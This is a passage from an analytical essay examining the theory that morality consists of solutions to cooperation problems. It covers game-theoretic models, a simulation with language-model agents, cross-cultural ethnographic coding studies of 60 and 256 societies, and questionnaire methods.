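Hamilton's rule explains why natural selection would favour parental love, but it is an awkward example of mutual gain, because the woman who feeds her sister ends up 2 units worse off while the gene becomes more common. The rule also isn't a game between two people. Curry's thesis lists three principal non-zero-sum games (the coordination game, the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken), and none of them represents kinship.

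Family duties also extend to people the rule doesn't cover, such as spouses. Curry and colleagues explain moral approval of marriage partly by the teamwork involved in raising children, which falls under coordination rather than kinship.

### Group: coordinating on one of two equilibria

Two hunters want to meet but have not agreed whether to go to the river or the ridge. Each gets 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't. Both going to the river and both going to the ridge are the game's two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither hunter can gain by switching alone. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they meet half the time and average 0.5 each.

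The payoffs don't favour either place, so the hunters need something else to guide them. Curry takes several solutions from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis, including conspicuous landmarks, communication, precedent and leadership. Animals use them too. Male midges hover over a conspicuous object, such as a post or a human head, and females go there to find them. Before they split up for the day, some baboon troops signal which distant water hole they will meet at.

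This model explains why people might value conformity to local customs, but it doesn't explain loyalty nearly as well. A hunter who goes to the ridge while his partner is at the river gets nothing, so nobody in this game is tempted to desert. A traitor, however, usually gains by betraying the group, a temptation captured by the prisoner's dilemma instead.

### Reciprocity: when cheating stops paying

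In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or cheat:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You cheat | You get 5, the other gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single meeting, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 3. Repeated meetings can change this. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

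Let w be the chance that the two will meet again after each meeting. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, a player can expect these totals:

- by playing tit-for-tat as well: 3/(1 − w)
- by always cheating: 5 + w/(1 − w)
- by alternately cheating and cooperating: 5/(1 − w²)

Tit-for-tat does better than constant cheating if w is above one half, but it does better than alternating only if w is above two thirds, so two thirds is the threshold above which no other strategy beats it. When w is two thirds, the players meet three times on average, and tit-for-tat and alternating both earn 9, while constant cheating earns 7. One further meeting would not be enough, even if it were certain, because cooperating twice earns 6, and so does cheating once and then being cheated in return.

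Parts of the strategy resemble familiar moral attitudes: its first move resembles trust, its response to cheating mild revenge, and its return to cooperation forgiveness. Vampire bats behave similarly. They regurgitate blood for roost-mates that found no food that night, but refuse those that have refused others. Punishment also discourages cheating. The temptation to cheat in this game is worth 2, so if people catch half of all cheats, a fine of more than 4 removes it.

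However, tit-for-tat isn't the only stable strategy. If the chance of meeting again is 80%, two tit-for-tat players earn 15 each and two constant cheats earn 5 each. A lone cheat among reciprocators earns only 9, and a lone reciprocator among cheats earns only 4, so in this model either strategy can last once it is common. Curry accepts that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many stable strategies and that nothing guarantees tit-for-tat will evolve.

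### Heroism, deference and property: avoiding a fight

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a game in 1973 to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. Two animals want the same thing, worth 4. A hawk fights for it and a dove withdraws if attacked. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 10. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left:

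| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A hawk does very well in a population of doves, but a dove does better in a population of hawks because it avoids injury. The stable proportion of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, here 4/10, or 40%. At that point hawks and doves both average a payoff of 1.2, and 16% of encounters still end in a fight.

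The animals can do better with a rule for who should withdraw. Suppose each fights if it had the prize first and withdraws if it arrived second. One always withdraws, so they never fight. An animal that arrives first half the time gets 4 in those encounters and 0 in the others, for an average of 2. In this population, a hawk that ignored the rule would average only 0.5, and a dove 1. Curry derives respect for property from this solution.

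Male speckled wood butterflies behave this way over patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A newcomer normally gives up within seconds, but when experimenters tricked two males into treating the same patch as their own, the fights lasted up to 40 seconds.

The opposite rule, under which newcomers keep the prize and owners give way, would also yield 2 and be just as stable. Curry acknowledges that the difference between the two sides can be arbitrary, as in a rule that whoever comes from the north should fight. The game shows why some convention is useful, but explaining why animals and people so often respect prior possession requires other facts, such as that an owner is usually already there and ready to defend the thing.

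Animals can also settle a dispute by comparing strength. If the weaker of two stags has a 30% chance of winning, it would average −5.8 by fighting, and the stronger would average −0.2. They both do better if the weaker one withdraws, which leaves it with 0 and gives the stronger one 4. They can find out who should withdraw by displaying their strength first. Curry and colleagues derive two moral types from this solution, heroism from the display of strength and deference from yielding to it.

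Generosity counts as heroic because an animal can also display its quality by making sacrifices that benefit others. Male Arabian babblers, which are social songbirds, compete to stand guard while the rest feed. Curry calls the virtues of deference "monkish", a term he takes from Hume, who used it to dismiss humility and self-denial as useless.

### Fairness: bargaining with different fallbacks

When two people want the same thing and can divide it, game theorists treat the dispute as a bargaining problem. The mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the split that maximises the product of what each gains beyond what they would get without an agreement.

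Suppose a landowner and a labourer can bring in 10 sacks of grain together. If neither has anything to fall back on, they should take 5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 and any other split gives a smaller product. If the landowner could get 4 sacks without this labourer, the best split becomes 7 for the landowner and 3 for the labourer, since each gains 3 over their fallback and the product of those gains is 9. An equal split would give 1 × 5 = 5.

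Many people would call a 7–3 split exploitation. Curry and colleagues list equality and impartiality as virtues under fairness, but their model produces equal shares only when both sides have equal bargaining power. Someone who thinks it unfair to profit from a labourer's desperation is objecting to the unequal bargaining power that determines the split.

People also disagree about what is fair when power isn't the issue. In their comment on the 60-society study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred equal shares. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, because people choosing between several stable agreements will prefer the one that benefits them most. This explains the disagreement,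 but it means the theory leaves open what fairness requires when people who share the value disagree about how to apply it.

### Whether the list follows from game theory

Curry's thesis had four types: kin altruism, coordination, reciprocity and conflict resolution. It divided conflict resolution into contests and possession, and did not list dividing a resource separately. In *Morality as Cooperation* (2016), Curry called his classification a "comprehensive taxonomy" of moral values. *Mapping morality with a compass* states more cautiously that a review of the literature suggests "at least" seven types.

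A literature review is a reasonable way to find types of cooperation, but it doesn't derive them from mathematics. There are 78 distinct games with just two players, two moves each and no ties in how a player ranks the outcomes, and nothing in game theory sorts them into seven types. The total also depends on how one counts. Contests produce two types because their solution has two roles, the strong party who displays and the weak one who yields. Reciprocity remains a single type, although trust, revenge and forgiveness have different roles in it too. Counting problems instead of solutions would give something closer to the original four.

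The games also overlap. When two people are likely to meet again, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both reciprocate and one where both cheat. Bargaining involves coordination too, because any split of the 10 sacks is stable if each side insists on its share.

Observers can find it hard to tell what kind of cooperation they are seeing. Two male baboons often join forces to take a female from a third, and primatologists long treated this as a trade of favours. Ronald Noë argued that each ally was taking his own chance of winning the female, with no favour to return. Human cooperation can be just as hard to classify. A man who shares meat with his village might be helping relatives, repaying a debt, showing off his skill or dividing the meat fairly.

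David Wong, who also commented on the 60-society study, suspects that the concept of cooperation is too broad to settle which form of it suits a given set of conditions. The list still leads to falsifiable predictions, such as that people's support for each of the seven types will vary independently, which researchers can test with questionnaires. But a failed prediction would count more against this particular list than against the idea that morality serves cooperation, and the words "at least" leave room for more types.

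### Why people feel obliged to cooperate

These models don't represent a sense of duty. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the same study, asks why people regard cooperation as an obligation instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, but presumably have no concept of right and wrong. He concludes that the demands of cooperation aren't enough to explain why morality emerged.

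Curry and colleagues argue that moral demands feel as if they come from outside us because other people impose them and because some acts promote cooperation whether we like it or not. A person acting alone can follow her own preferences, but people who want to cooperate need to agree on what to do, so they appeal to something beyond their preferences.

This explains why a sense of obligation would be useful, but not why people feel it about only some solutions. When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits. Two friends who manage this have solved a coordination problem, but neither is likely to think the other virtuous. Step 3 of the argument needs a further condition to distinguish the solutions people moralise from those they merely find convenient. Temptation to deviate from the solution might be part of that condition, though the model for the group type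 includes no such temptation.

Philosophers have raised similar objections to evolutionary models of justice. Justin D'Arms pointed out that if people learned to share simply by noticing what they lose when they don't, they would have no need for guilt. J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many such models, came to think the models would apply equally well to people who punished cheats by calculation and felt nothing. Volkov, who defends the approach, agrees that modellers often don't specify what they want to explain, and suggests adding emotions to the models, defined by what they do. Such models might explain why guilt evolved, but the seven types come from games without emotions.

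The economist Herbert Gintis offers another explanation in his comment on the study. He argues that because humans, unlike other animals, make up and keep changing the rules of their social life, they need to take satisfaction in following rules and feel ashamed of breaking them. It remains disputed whether a capacity for moral judgement evolved for a purpose of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* contrasts that possibility with the view that morality is a "cultural veneer" over an amoral human nature.

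People could agree about the seven types for different reasons. If people have a separate evolved disposition for each kind of cooperation, as Curry and colleagues expect, the types should be part of human psychology everywhere. If people instead have a general capacity to learn rules, they could moralise almost anything, and the seven types would be common because most societies need rules about the same problems. Surveys could find the same approval of cooperation in either case.

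### Whether dominance is a form of cooperation

Curry and colleagues use "cooperation" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. It covers competing in a less destructive way as well as working together towards something. The weaker stag that walks away with nothing is cooperating in this broader sense, and it gains by doing so because it gets 0 instead of an average of −5.8.

But a mugging fits the same description. The mugger displays a knife, the victim hands over a wallet, and both avoid a fight that would have left them worse off. Few people would call this cooperation or praise the mugger for it. Curry and colleagues could reply that the victim owned the wallet, so the rule about property should have decided who kept it. That seems right, but the hawk–dove game doesn't show why possession should override strength, since deferring to the possessor and deferring to the stronger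 party are both stable rules.

Gintis's account also raises doubts about deference. He argues that lethal weapons broke up chimpanzee-style hierarchy, because anyone could kill the strongest man in his sleep. Groups then controlled their leaders, who had to persuade others instead of intimidating them. If he is right, respect for a leader may owe little to contests of strength. He welcomes the study's results, but his summary of its common moral principles omits deference to superiors.

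Curry's thesis contains material for a better explanation. Dominant chimpanzees often break up fights by supporting the weaker side or intervening impartially, and followers benefit from the peace. Leaders also help groups decide where to go. This is cooperation in the ordinary sense, but it solves a coordination problem, so some forms of deference would belong under the group type. Bravery in battle might belong there too, since it protects a fighter's companions.

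### Other cooperative accounts of morality

Some researchers derive morality from fewer problems of cooperation than Curry does. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, writing with Amrisha Vaish, describes human morality as "a set of skills and motives for cooperating with others". In his account, early humans came to depend on partners to get food. They learned to think of themselves and a partner as "we", and to accept that each could hold the other to their joint commitment. As groups grew larger, people extended this attitude to the customs of the whole group.

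Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber start from the idea that people compete to be chosen as partners. Others will leave out anyone who offers them too little and exploit anyone who offers too much, so it is in each person's interest to share burdens and benefits impartially.

Curry and colleagues argue that earlier cooperative accounts focused narrowly, usually on helping relatives and returning favours, and neglected coordination and conflict resolution. Their theory covers more, but Tomasello has more to say about obligation, because in his account partners make demands on each other from the start. Partner choice also improves on the bargaining model of fairness. If the labourer can easily join another harvest and get 4 sacks, both sides have the same fallback, and Nash's solution returns to 5–5.

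The accounts are compatible in many respects, since people could have learned to feel bound by joint commitments and then applied that feeling to several kinds of problem. They differ more over what structure people's values share, because if a single attitude towards partners underlies morality, there is less reason to expect people everywhere to separate their values into seven types.

### A simulation with language-model agents

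In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested which moral dispositions survive in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. A language model controlled each agent, which could remember past events, talk to others and plan ahead. Agents could gather plants safely or hunt animals, which was riskier but easier in a group. They could also share food, rob or fight each other, and reproduce.

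Each run began with four kinds of agents, two of each. Universal agents helped everyone, even those who exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who treated others well, kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody, including their own children. Offspring always inherited their parents' disposition. The table shows the number of runs in which each kind still had living members after 80 time steps. More than one kind could survive in a run.

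| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dispositions hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. They found that selfish agents saw one another as rivals and attacked first. When agents couldn't see each other's dispositions, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a cheat, whereas universal agents didn't need to judge anyone and survived every time.

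The totals support the general conclusion, but the differences within each setting are small. With plentiful food, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. In the other settings, a difference of three runs to two could easily be chance. The pattern fits Curry's expectation that different conditions favour different forms of cooperation, since kin-focused agents did best when food was plentiful and died out when it was scarce. Kin-focused agents also did best with two other language models, which Zhou and colleagues tested only with plentiful food.

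Some of the result follows from how Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness. Newborn agents started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents, which selfish parents never gave them. The simulation also had no mutation, so it couldn't show whether selfishness would spread if a selfish agent were born into a cooperative group.

The simulation is a weaker test of the seven types than of cooperation in general. Zhou and colleagues took their four dispositions from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of moral concern. They included no dispositions for deference or respecting property, and the simulation had no competition for mates, which Curry considers an important source of heroic displays.

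The agents also did not develop a morality of their own, because their prompts assigned each of them a disposition and they checked that their plans matched it before acting. Researchers could leave out the dispositions and see whether agents start to praise and blame one another for the conduct in Curry's table. But language models learn from human writing, so agents that condemned theft might only be repeating what people have written about it.

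## Shared approval: the records of 60 and of 256 societies

If morals are solutions to problems of cooperation, people everywhere should call those solutions good. Curry and colleagues tested this prediction against ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. Earlier researchers had compared some of these values across cultures, but none had examined all seven types in the same body of evidence.

### From 3,460 paragraphs to 962 judgements

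The material came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies whose paragraphs anthropologists have labelled by subject. Curry and colleagues used the archive's stratified random sample, which draws societies from each of six world regions. The sample includes the Maasai, the Hopi, Highland Scots and Koreans. A society qualified only if the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on it and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed there for more than a year.

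The researchers first took every paragraph labelled "Ethics" or "Norms". They then searched for paragraphs that combined a moral word, such as "duty", with a word related to one of the types, such as "solidarity" for the group type. After removing duplicates, they had 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009.

A codebook listed examples of conduct for each type. The entry for family included helping a brother, siding with your family in a dispute and avenging a relative's death. For each paragraph, the coders decided whether it showed that people considered such conduct good or bad. Curry and Mullins read all 3,460 paragraphs and picked out 1,426 as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded those 1,426, and the three then resolved every disagreement by discussion.

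In the end, 761 paragraphs contained a moral judgement about at least one type. They yielded 962 judgements, of which 961 were positive.

| Type | Positive judgements | Societies | Share of the 60 | Coder agreement before discussion (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 218 | 54 | 90% | .75 |
| Family | 214 | 47 | 78% | .52 |
| Group | 127 | 44 | 73% | .47 |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 43 | 72% | .66 |
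| Deference | 133 | 35 | 58% | .56 |
| Heroism | 101 | 32 | 53% | .65 |
| Fairness | 17 | 9 | 15% | .14 |

The ratio of 961 to 1 is evidence of shared approval, because when ethnographers recorded a judgement on these kinds of conduct, it was almost always favourable. The percentages measure how widely the types were found, and they are much less impressive. On average, the coders found 4.4 of the seven types in each society.

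### Open theft on Chuuk

The one negative judgement comes from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that people there admired open theft because it showed the thief was dominant and not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk describe respect for property as good, and Curry and colleagues think the display of strength overrode that respect in this case.

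In 18 other passages, two of the types conflict, and half of these conflicts are about family and group. The ethnographers described them as dilemmas and did not call either side wrong.

The theory predicts that people will condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger form, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. This could explain the exception on Chuuk, but it is hard to say what larger cooperation the thief there was serving. An open theft may deter the neighbours from picking a fight with him, but they would have had no reason to fight him if he had left their things alone.

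### Whether the coding favoured approval

The instructions to coders made positive judgements easy to find. Coders could count an ethnographer's mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. But "property rights" is often the ethnographer's own term. An ethnographer who writes that a quarrel over a field was about property rights may have told us nothing about what the villagers admire. Property is also the type with the most positive judgements.

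Some entries in the codebook describe conduct in words that already praise it, such as being a loving mother or being courageous. If a people looked down on men who rush into a fight, their ethnographer would probably call those men reckless, and a coder looking for bravery would find nothing to record. The search terms raise the same problem. Curry and colleagues report searching for "brave", "hero" and "coward" under heroism, and for "fair" and "unfair" under fairness. All of these words already contain the judgement that the study was meant to test. The family terms do include "nepotism", which means helping relatives when one shouldn't. The search supplied at most half of the paragraphs, and the rest came from the archive's own labels.

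A third difficulty is that opposite conduct can count for the same type. The codebook lists both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise as reciprocity. A society that admires vengeance and one that admires forgiveness would therefore both count as approving of reciprocity.

The result still has some value despite these problems, because much of the codebook describes conduct in neutral terms, such as paying a debt, not trespassing or passing on property to one's children, which people could easily have disapproved of. The coders also never disagreed about whether a judgement was positive or negative, only about whether a paragraph contained one. But the third coder saw only the paragraphs that Curry and Mullins had selected, so could not have caught a counterexample they had missed. A stricter study would give coders only neutral descriptions, such as "he went first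 into the fight", and have them record what people thought of him.

### Fairness

Coders agreed far less about fairness than about any other type, as measured by kappa. Kappa measures how much two sets of codes agree beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The codes for fairness matched on 87% of the 1,426 paragraphs, but chance alone would have produced a match on about 85%, because most paragraphs had nothing to do with fairness.

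Curry and Mullins agreed with the third coder that fairness was present in 22 paragraphs. They saw it in another 37 where the third coder did not, and the third coder saw it in 148 where they did not. The coders disagreed mainly because the third coder had included sharing in general, while Curry and Mullins were looking for cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, or impartially divided the proceeds of joint work. After the discussion, only 17 paragraphs remained, fewer than the 22 the coders had first agreed on.

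Curry and colleagues were strict about what counted as fairness because their sources praised sharing a great deal, but it was often unclear whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or the whole group, so the praise could have belonged to several types. The figure of 15% depends heavily on this decision. Under the third coder's looser definition, fairness would have looked much more common but also been harder to tell apart from family and group.

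### How many exceptions the sample could have missed

Finding no society that condemns a type is stronger evidence if many societies had a view on it. Suppose that, of all the societies that pass judgement on a type, a share *p* condemns it. The chance that a random sample of *n* such societies includes none that condemn it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we are willing to be wrong one time in twenty, we can set this chance at 5% and work out the highest rate of condemnation that the sample leaves open:

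p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If about 5% of the societies that judge the matter condemned respecting property, a sample of 54, the number with data on property, would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The equivalent share is between 6% and 7% for family, group and reciprocity, and between 8% and 9% for deference and heroism. For fairness, with only nine societies, it is about 28%. The 60-society study therefore cannot rule out that more than a quarter of the societies that judge the matter condemn dividing things fairly, though this seems very unlikely on general grounds.

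The calculation also treats each society as an independent case, but societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Ten peoples who learned a rule from the same missionaries provide little more evidence than one. The archive's sample was designed to reduce this overlap, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that some remains. If the 54 societies with property counted as only 27 independent cases, the limit for property would rise from about 5% to about 10%.

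### Gaps in the record

The records have large gaps, and the ethnographers who wrote them were not trying to list anyone's values. The coders found only one of the seven types for the Somali and only one for the Khasi of India, though both peoples very likely admire more than that. Curry and colleagues found more types in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs (a correlation of .43). They conclude that uneven coverage explains much of the variation between societies, and that fuller records would have shown more of the seven types.

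This is probably right in direction, but a correlation of .43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies. The rest could come from what the ethnographers chose to write about, how broadly the codebook defined each type, or real differences in what people value. Breadth clearly matters, because there are many ways to help one's family, while the codebook listed few ways to be fair and included only bravery under heroism, even though the theory also includes generosity.

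Curry and colleagues also suggest that people in these societies may have dealt with relatives, fellow villagers and superiors much more often than with strangers of equal standing, and so had less use for fairness than for the other values. If so, the low figure for fairness reflects a real difference in emphasis, and better records would not remove it.

The study of 60 societies found no significant difference between regions in how often the types appeared. But each of the six regions has only about ten societies, so the test could have missed quite large differences. The study gives good reason to think that property, family, group and reciprocity are very widespread. It found evidence for deference and heroism in slightly more than half of the sample, and it does not establish that fairness is shared across societies.

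### What would count against the theory

In his comment on the study, Bloom says he isn't sure what would falsify the theory. He asks whether it would be a problem if some society did not think it good to respect prior possession, and whether it would matter if everyone in that society were two years old. He also mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and communities of anarchists that would reject deference to superiors. He asks whether these people are evidence against the theory or can be ignored.

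Curry and colleagues reply that they looked for such cases and found none, so people with these views must be outliers. They suggest several explanations. Utilitarians and anarchists might be the extremes of a normal spread of opinion, or people who don't face the relevant problem, for instance because they have few family commitments. They might be trying to invent new morals that will fail because they are not stable solutions. Or they might reject one form of cooperation in favor of another that they value more.

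The reply deals better with the utilitarians than with the anarchists. The prediction is about what societies approve of, so a few dissenting philosophers don't count against it. An anarchist community might, but the archive's sample was unlikely to include one, because few communes have 1,200 pages of ethnography written about them. We therefore can't infer much about how common such communities are from finding none in these 60 societies.

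Ethnographers also tend to describe a society as if everyone in it agreed. If elders tell an ethnographer that the young owe them respect, the ethnographer may record that the whole society values deference, even if the young disagree.

The last explanation is the most worrying, because it could account for almost any counterexample. With seven types of cooperation to choose from, a researcher can usually find one that the condemned conduct harmed. The researcher could say that a people despised bravery because it threatened the group's unity, or deference because it was unfair. Curry and colleagues' other explanations are easier to test. If they are right, people who reject duties to kin should have fewer relatives to look after, and communities without deference should break up sooner than others. The explanation from conflict would become testable too if one set of coders judged which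 conduct served the larger cooperation before learning what the society approved of.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the analysis to the rest of the archive. Coding by hand would have taken too long, so they built a dictionary of moral words and had a computer count them.

They began in 2020 by listing words and phrases for the virtue and vice of each of the seven types. Five colleagues who knew the theory added more. They then expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and removed mistakes by hand, such as a long list of synonyms for male genitalia under "member". The finished list for deference includes "fealty" and "second fiddle", and the one for fairness includes "split the difference".

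Of the 331 societies in the archive, 256 had paragraphs labelled "Ethics". These came to 9,653 paragraphs and 1.6 million words. The 256 societies include the original 60, so 196 were new.

Alfano and colleagues checked the dictionary against the earlier hand coding. Each list of words predicted its own type better than the other six lists did, and the predictions were right about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how well the dictionary worked. The hand coders found family values in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs from the original societies. The dictionary found 110 of those, but also flagged 469 paragraphs that the coders had not counted. A program that always answered "no family values here" would have been right 94% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from .08 for fairness to .25 for family.

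These false positives add up when whole societies are scored, because one flagged paragraph can be enough to count a society as holding a value. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each type.

| | Family | Group | Reciprocity | Heroism | Deference | Fairness | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 60, by hand | 78 | 73 | 72 | 53 | 58 | 15 | 90 |
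| Original 60, by dictionary | 88 | 95 | 88 | 92 | 92 | 58 | 85 |
| Other 196, by dictionary | 78 | 88 | 69 | 78 | 81 | 43 | 76 |

The dictionary almost quadrupled the apparent frequency of fairness in the original societies. Its figures for heroism are also high, partly because it counts generosity as well as bravery. Alfano and colleagues argue that it probably overestimates by a similar amount in the new societies, so the true figures there should be close to the hand-coded ones for the original 60. But the dictionary found every type less often in the new societies, by 7 to 19 percentage points, so a similar correction would put the true figures for the 196 somewhat below those for the 60. Most of the types still appear to be present in most societies, but the evidence is indirect.

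### Differences between regions and ways of life

Because the dictionary measures how often words occur, Alfano and colleagues could compare how prominent each moral type was across societies. Words for heroism made up 0.91% of the text in paragraphs about European societies and 0.27% in those about North American ones. Words for deference were about three times as common in Oceania as in South America. Words for heroism were most common in the records of pastoralists, and words for family were most common in those of intensive agriculturalists.

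Alfano and colleagues call these differences minor because region never explained more than about 6% of the variation between paragraphs. But paragraphs vary greatly for reasons unrelated to region, and at least half contain no words from any given list. A threefold difference between regional averages can therefore account for only a small share of the total variation. The researchers also compared individual paragraphs, so a much-studied people is counted many times.

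It is also unclear whether the differences are in people's values or in what ethnographers wrote about. Words for property were rarest in commercial economies, at 0.04% of the text against about 0.15% or more elsewhere. People who live by buying and selling are unlikely to care least about property. Ethnographers of commercial societies more likely discussed ownership under headings such as law or trade instead of "Ethics".

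### Whether counting words can detect approval

Alfano and colleagues admit that a count of family words gives the same score to "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad". They mention the passage in Matthew's gospel where Jesus says he has come to set a man against his father. The passage is full of family words but does not praise family loyalty. The extended study therefore adds evidence of shared presence but not of shared approval. Alfano and colleagues consider this a small problem because 99.9% of the earlier judgements were positive. But that figure comes from the original 60 societies, and a larger study would need to test whether it holds elsewhere.

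When they read some of the highlighted paragraphs, they did find apparent exceptions:

- One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Their heroes are healers, and they regard violent or proud men as misfits.
- An account of the Navajo denied that they feel a moral obligation to return help. Another ethnographer had written that they insist on repaying every debt.
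- Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Greek shepherds admired an animal thief who got away with it, and even his victims did. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other.

Alfano and colleagues see these as conflicts between the types rather than rejections of any of them. This is convincing for the Greek shepherds, whose ethnographer adds that the thief's courage does not make the theft lawful. The Bedouin case would not have counted against property in the 60-society study, because its codebook covered only theft from one's own group. Conflict between types explains the !Kung case less well. The !Kung may admire other kinds of courage, such as enduring pain, but the passage suggests that they reject the display of fighting strength from which Curry derives heroism. The passage also contains the words "honor" and "brave", so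 it would count as evidence that the !Kung value heroism in a study based on word counts.

The two accounts of the Navajo show how much the coding depends on the ethnographer. A coder who had read only one of them would have recorded either a firm duty of reciprocity or no duty at all, depending on which one it was. Researchers could now use a language model to classify all 9,653 paragraphs by whether they describe approval or disapproval, and have people check a sample. Alfano and colleagues recommend trying such models, which were not available when they began.

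### Evidence from other research

Earlier comparative studies mostly found that people approve of cooperation, though they covered fewer types of cooperation. Curry and colleagues cite a survey of ten foraging societies by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found approval of helping kin and disapproval of stealing in all ten, but disapproval of cheating in only five. Weeden and Kurzban compared answers to the World Values Survey from about 90 countries and found that a person's country explained about 9% of the variation in judgements on matters such as lying, against 22% for sexual and reproductive matters. The survey answers are useful support because people gave them directly, not through an ethnographer.

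The findings on revenge are less reassuring. Ericksen and Horton found that people considered vengeance by a victim's relatives legitimate in 90 of 168 societies. Curry and colleagues cite this as evidence that reciprocity is widely thought good. But people in the other 78 societies did not consider such vengeance legitimate, and Curry and colleagues also list avenging a relative as an example of family values. Some of the 78 may have lacked the custom. If many of them condemned it, then societies can approve of a type while disagreeing about conduct that the codebook lists under it.

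All of these researchers decided in advance what to look for. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead derives categories from traditional societies' own lists of acts that bring divine punishment. The article questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns outside the West. The 60-society study could not have answered that question because its codebook had no category for values outside the seven.

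In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke used a catalogue of folklore from 943 pre-industrial groups to study what societies emphasise. He compared how often each group's tales involved impartial values, such as justice, fairness and equality, with how often they involved values tied to particular relationships, such as family, homeland and obedience. Groups whose tales mentioned trade and money more often also gave more space to impartial values. An increase of one standard deviation in the importance of markets went with an increase of 0.40 standard deviations in the emphasis on impartial values relative to values tied to particular relationships.

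The pattern held when Enke compared only neighbouring groups less than 100 kilometres apart. He also accounted for groups with related languages not being independent cases. To see whether markets might cause the difference, he looked at closeness to old trade routes and variety in the local ecology, which encourage trade but are unlikely to result from a people's morals. Groups whose location favoured trade also told more tales about impartial values, which he treats as tentative evidence that markets shape morality. In an article for the IMF (2025), he describes a similar contrast between societies with strong extended families, which put loyalty to family and local community first, and societies with looser kinship, which tend to extend fairness to strangers.

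Enke's results fit Curry and colleagues' suggestion that fairness was rare in their sample because people seldom dealt with strangers as equals. They also make it less likely that the variation in the ethnographies is due entirely to gaps in the record, since his measure comes from stories that people told each other. But Enke counted words too, and he warns that a storyteller can mention a value in order to mock it. For example, a story about a man ruined by his greedy brothers would still count as a story about family.

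## Separate types: the questionnaire evidence

Ethnographies and folk tales rarely show whether people treat the seven types as separate values. To find out, researchers need many individuals' answers to the same questions. Morality-as-cooperation predicts that support for the types varies independently, so someone who cares unusually much about family need not care unusually much about property. Curry and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to test this prediction, and researchers in several countries have since translated it.

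### How to tell one type from seven

Factor analysis explains the correlations among people's answers with a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors. Suppose a questionnaire has two questions about family and two about property, and each answer depends on the person's attitude to that topic with a strength, called a loading, of .8. Two questions on the same topic should then correlate at .8 × .8 = .64. If the two attitudes correlate at .5, a family question and a property question should correlate at .8 × .5 × .8 = .32.

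If a single moral attitude affected all four answers equally, every pair of answers would have the same correlation. The single value that best fits these figures is .43, which is much too low for pairs within a type and too high for pairs between types. Two factors therefore explain the answers better than one.

In exploratory factor analysis, software searches for the grouping of questions that best explains the answers. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the grouping in advance and measure how well it reproduces the correlations. Curry and colleagues used three measures of fit:

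- SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and observed correlations. Below .08 is good.
- RMSEA also measures misfit, but makes allowance for how complicated the model is. Below .05 is good, and .05 to .08 is mediocre.
- CFI compares the model with one in which no two answers are related. A CFI of .90, the usual minimum, means that the model removes 90% of the other one's misfit.

Researchers also check reliability, meaning how strongly people's answers to the questions about one type correlate. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. Three questions with an average correlation of about .44 have an alpha of .70, which most researchers accept.

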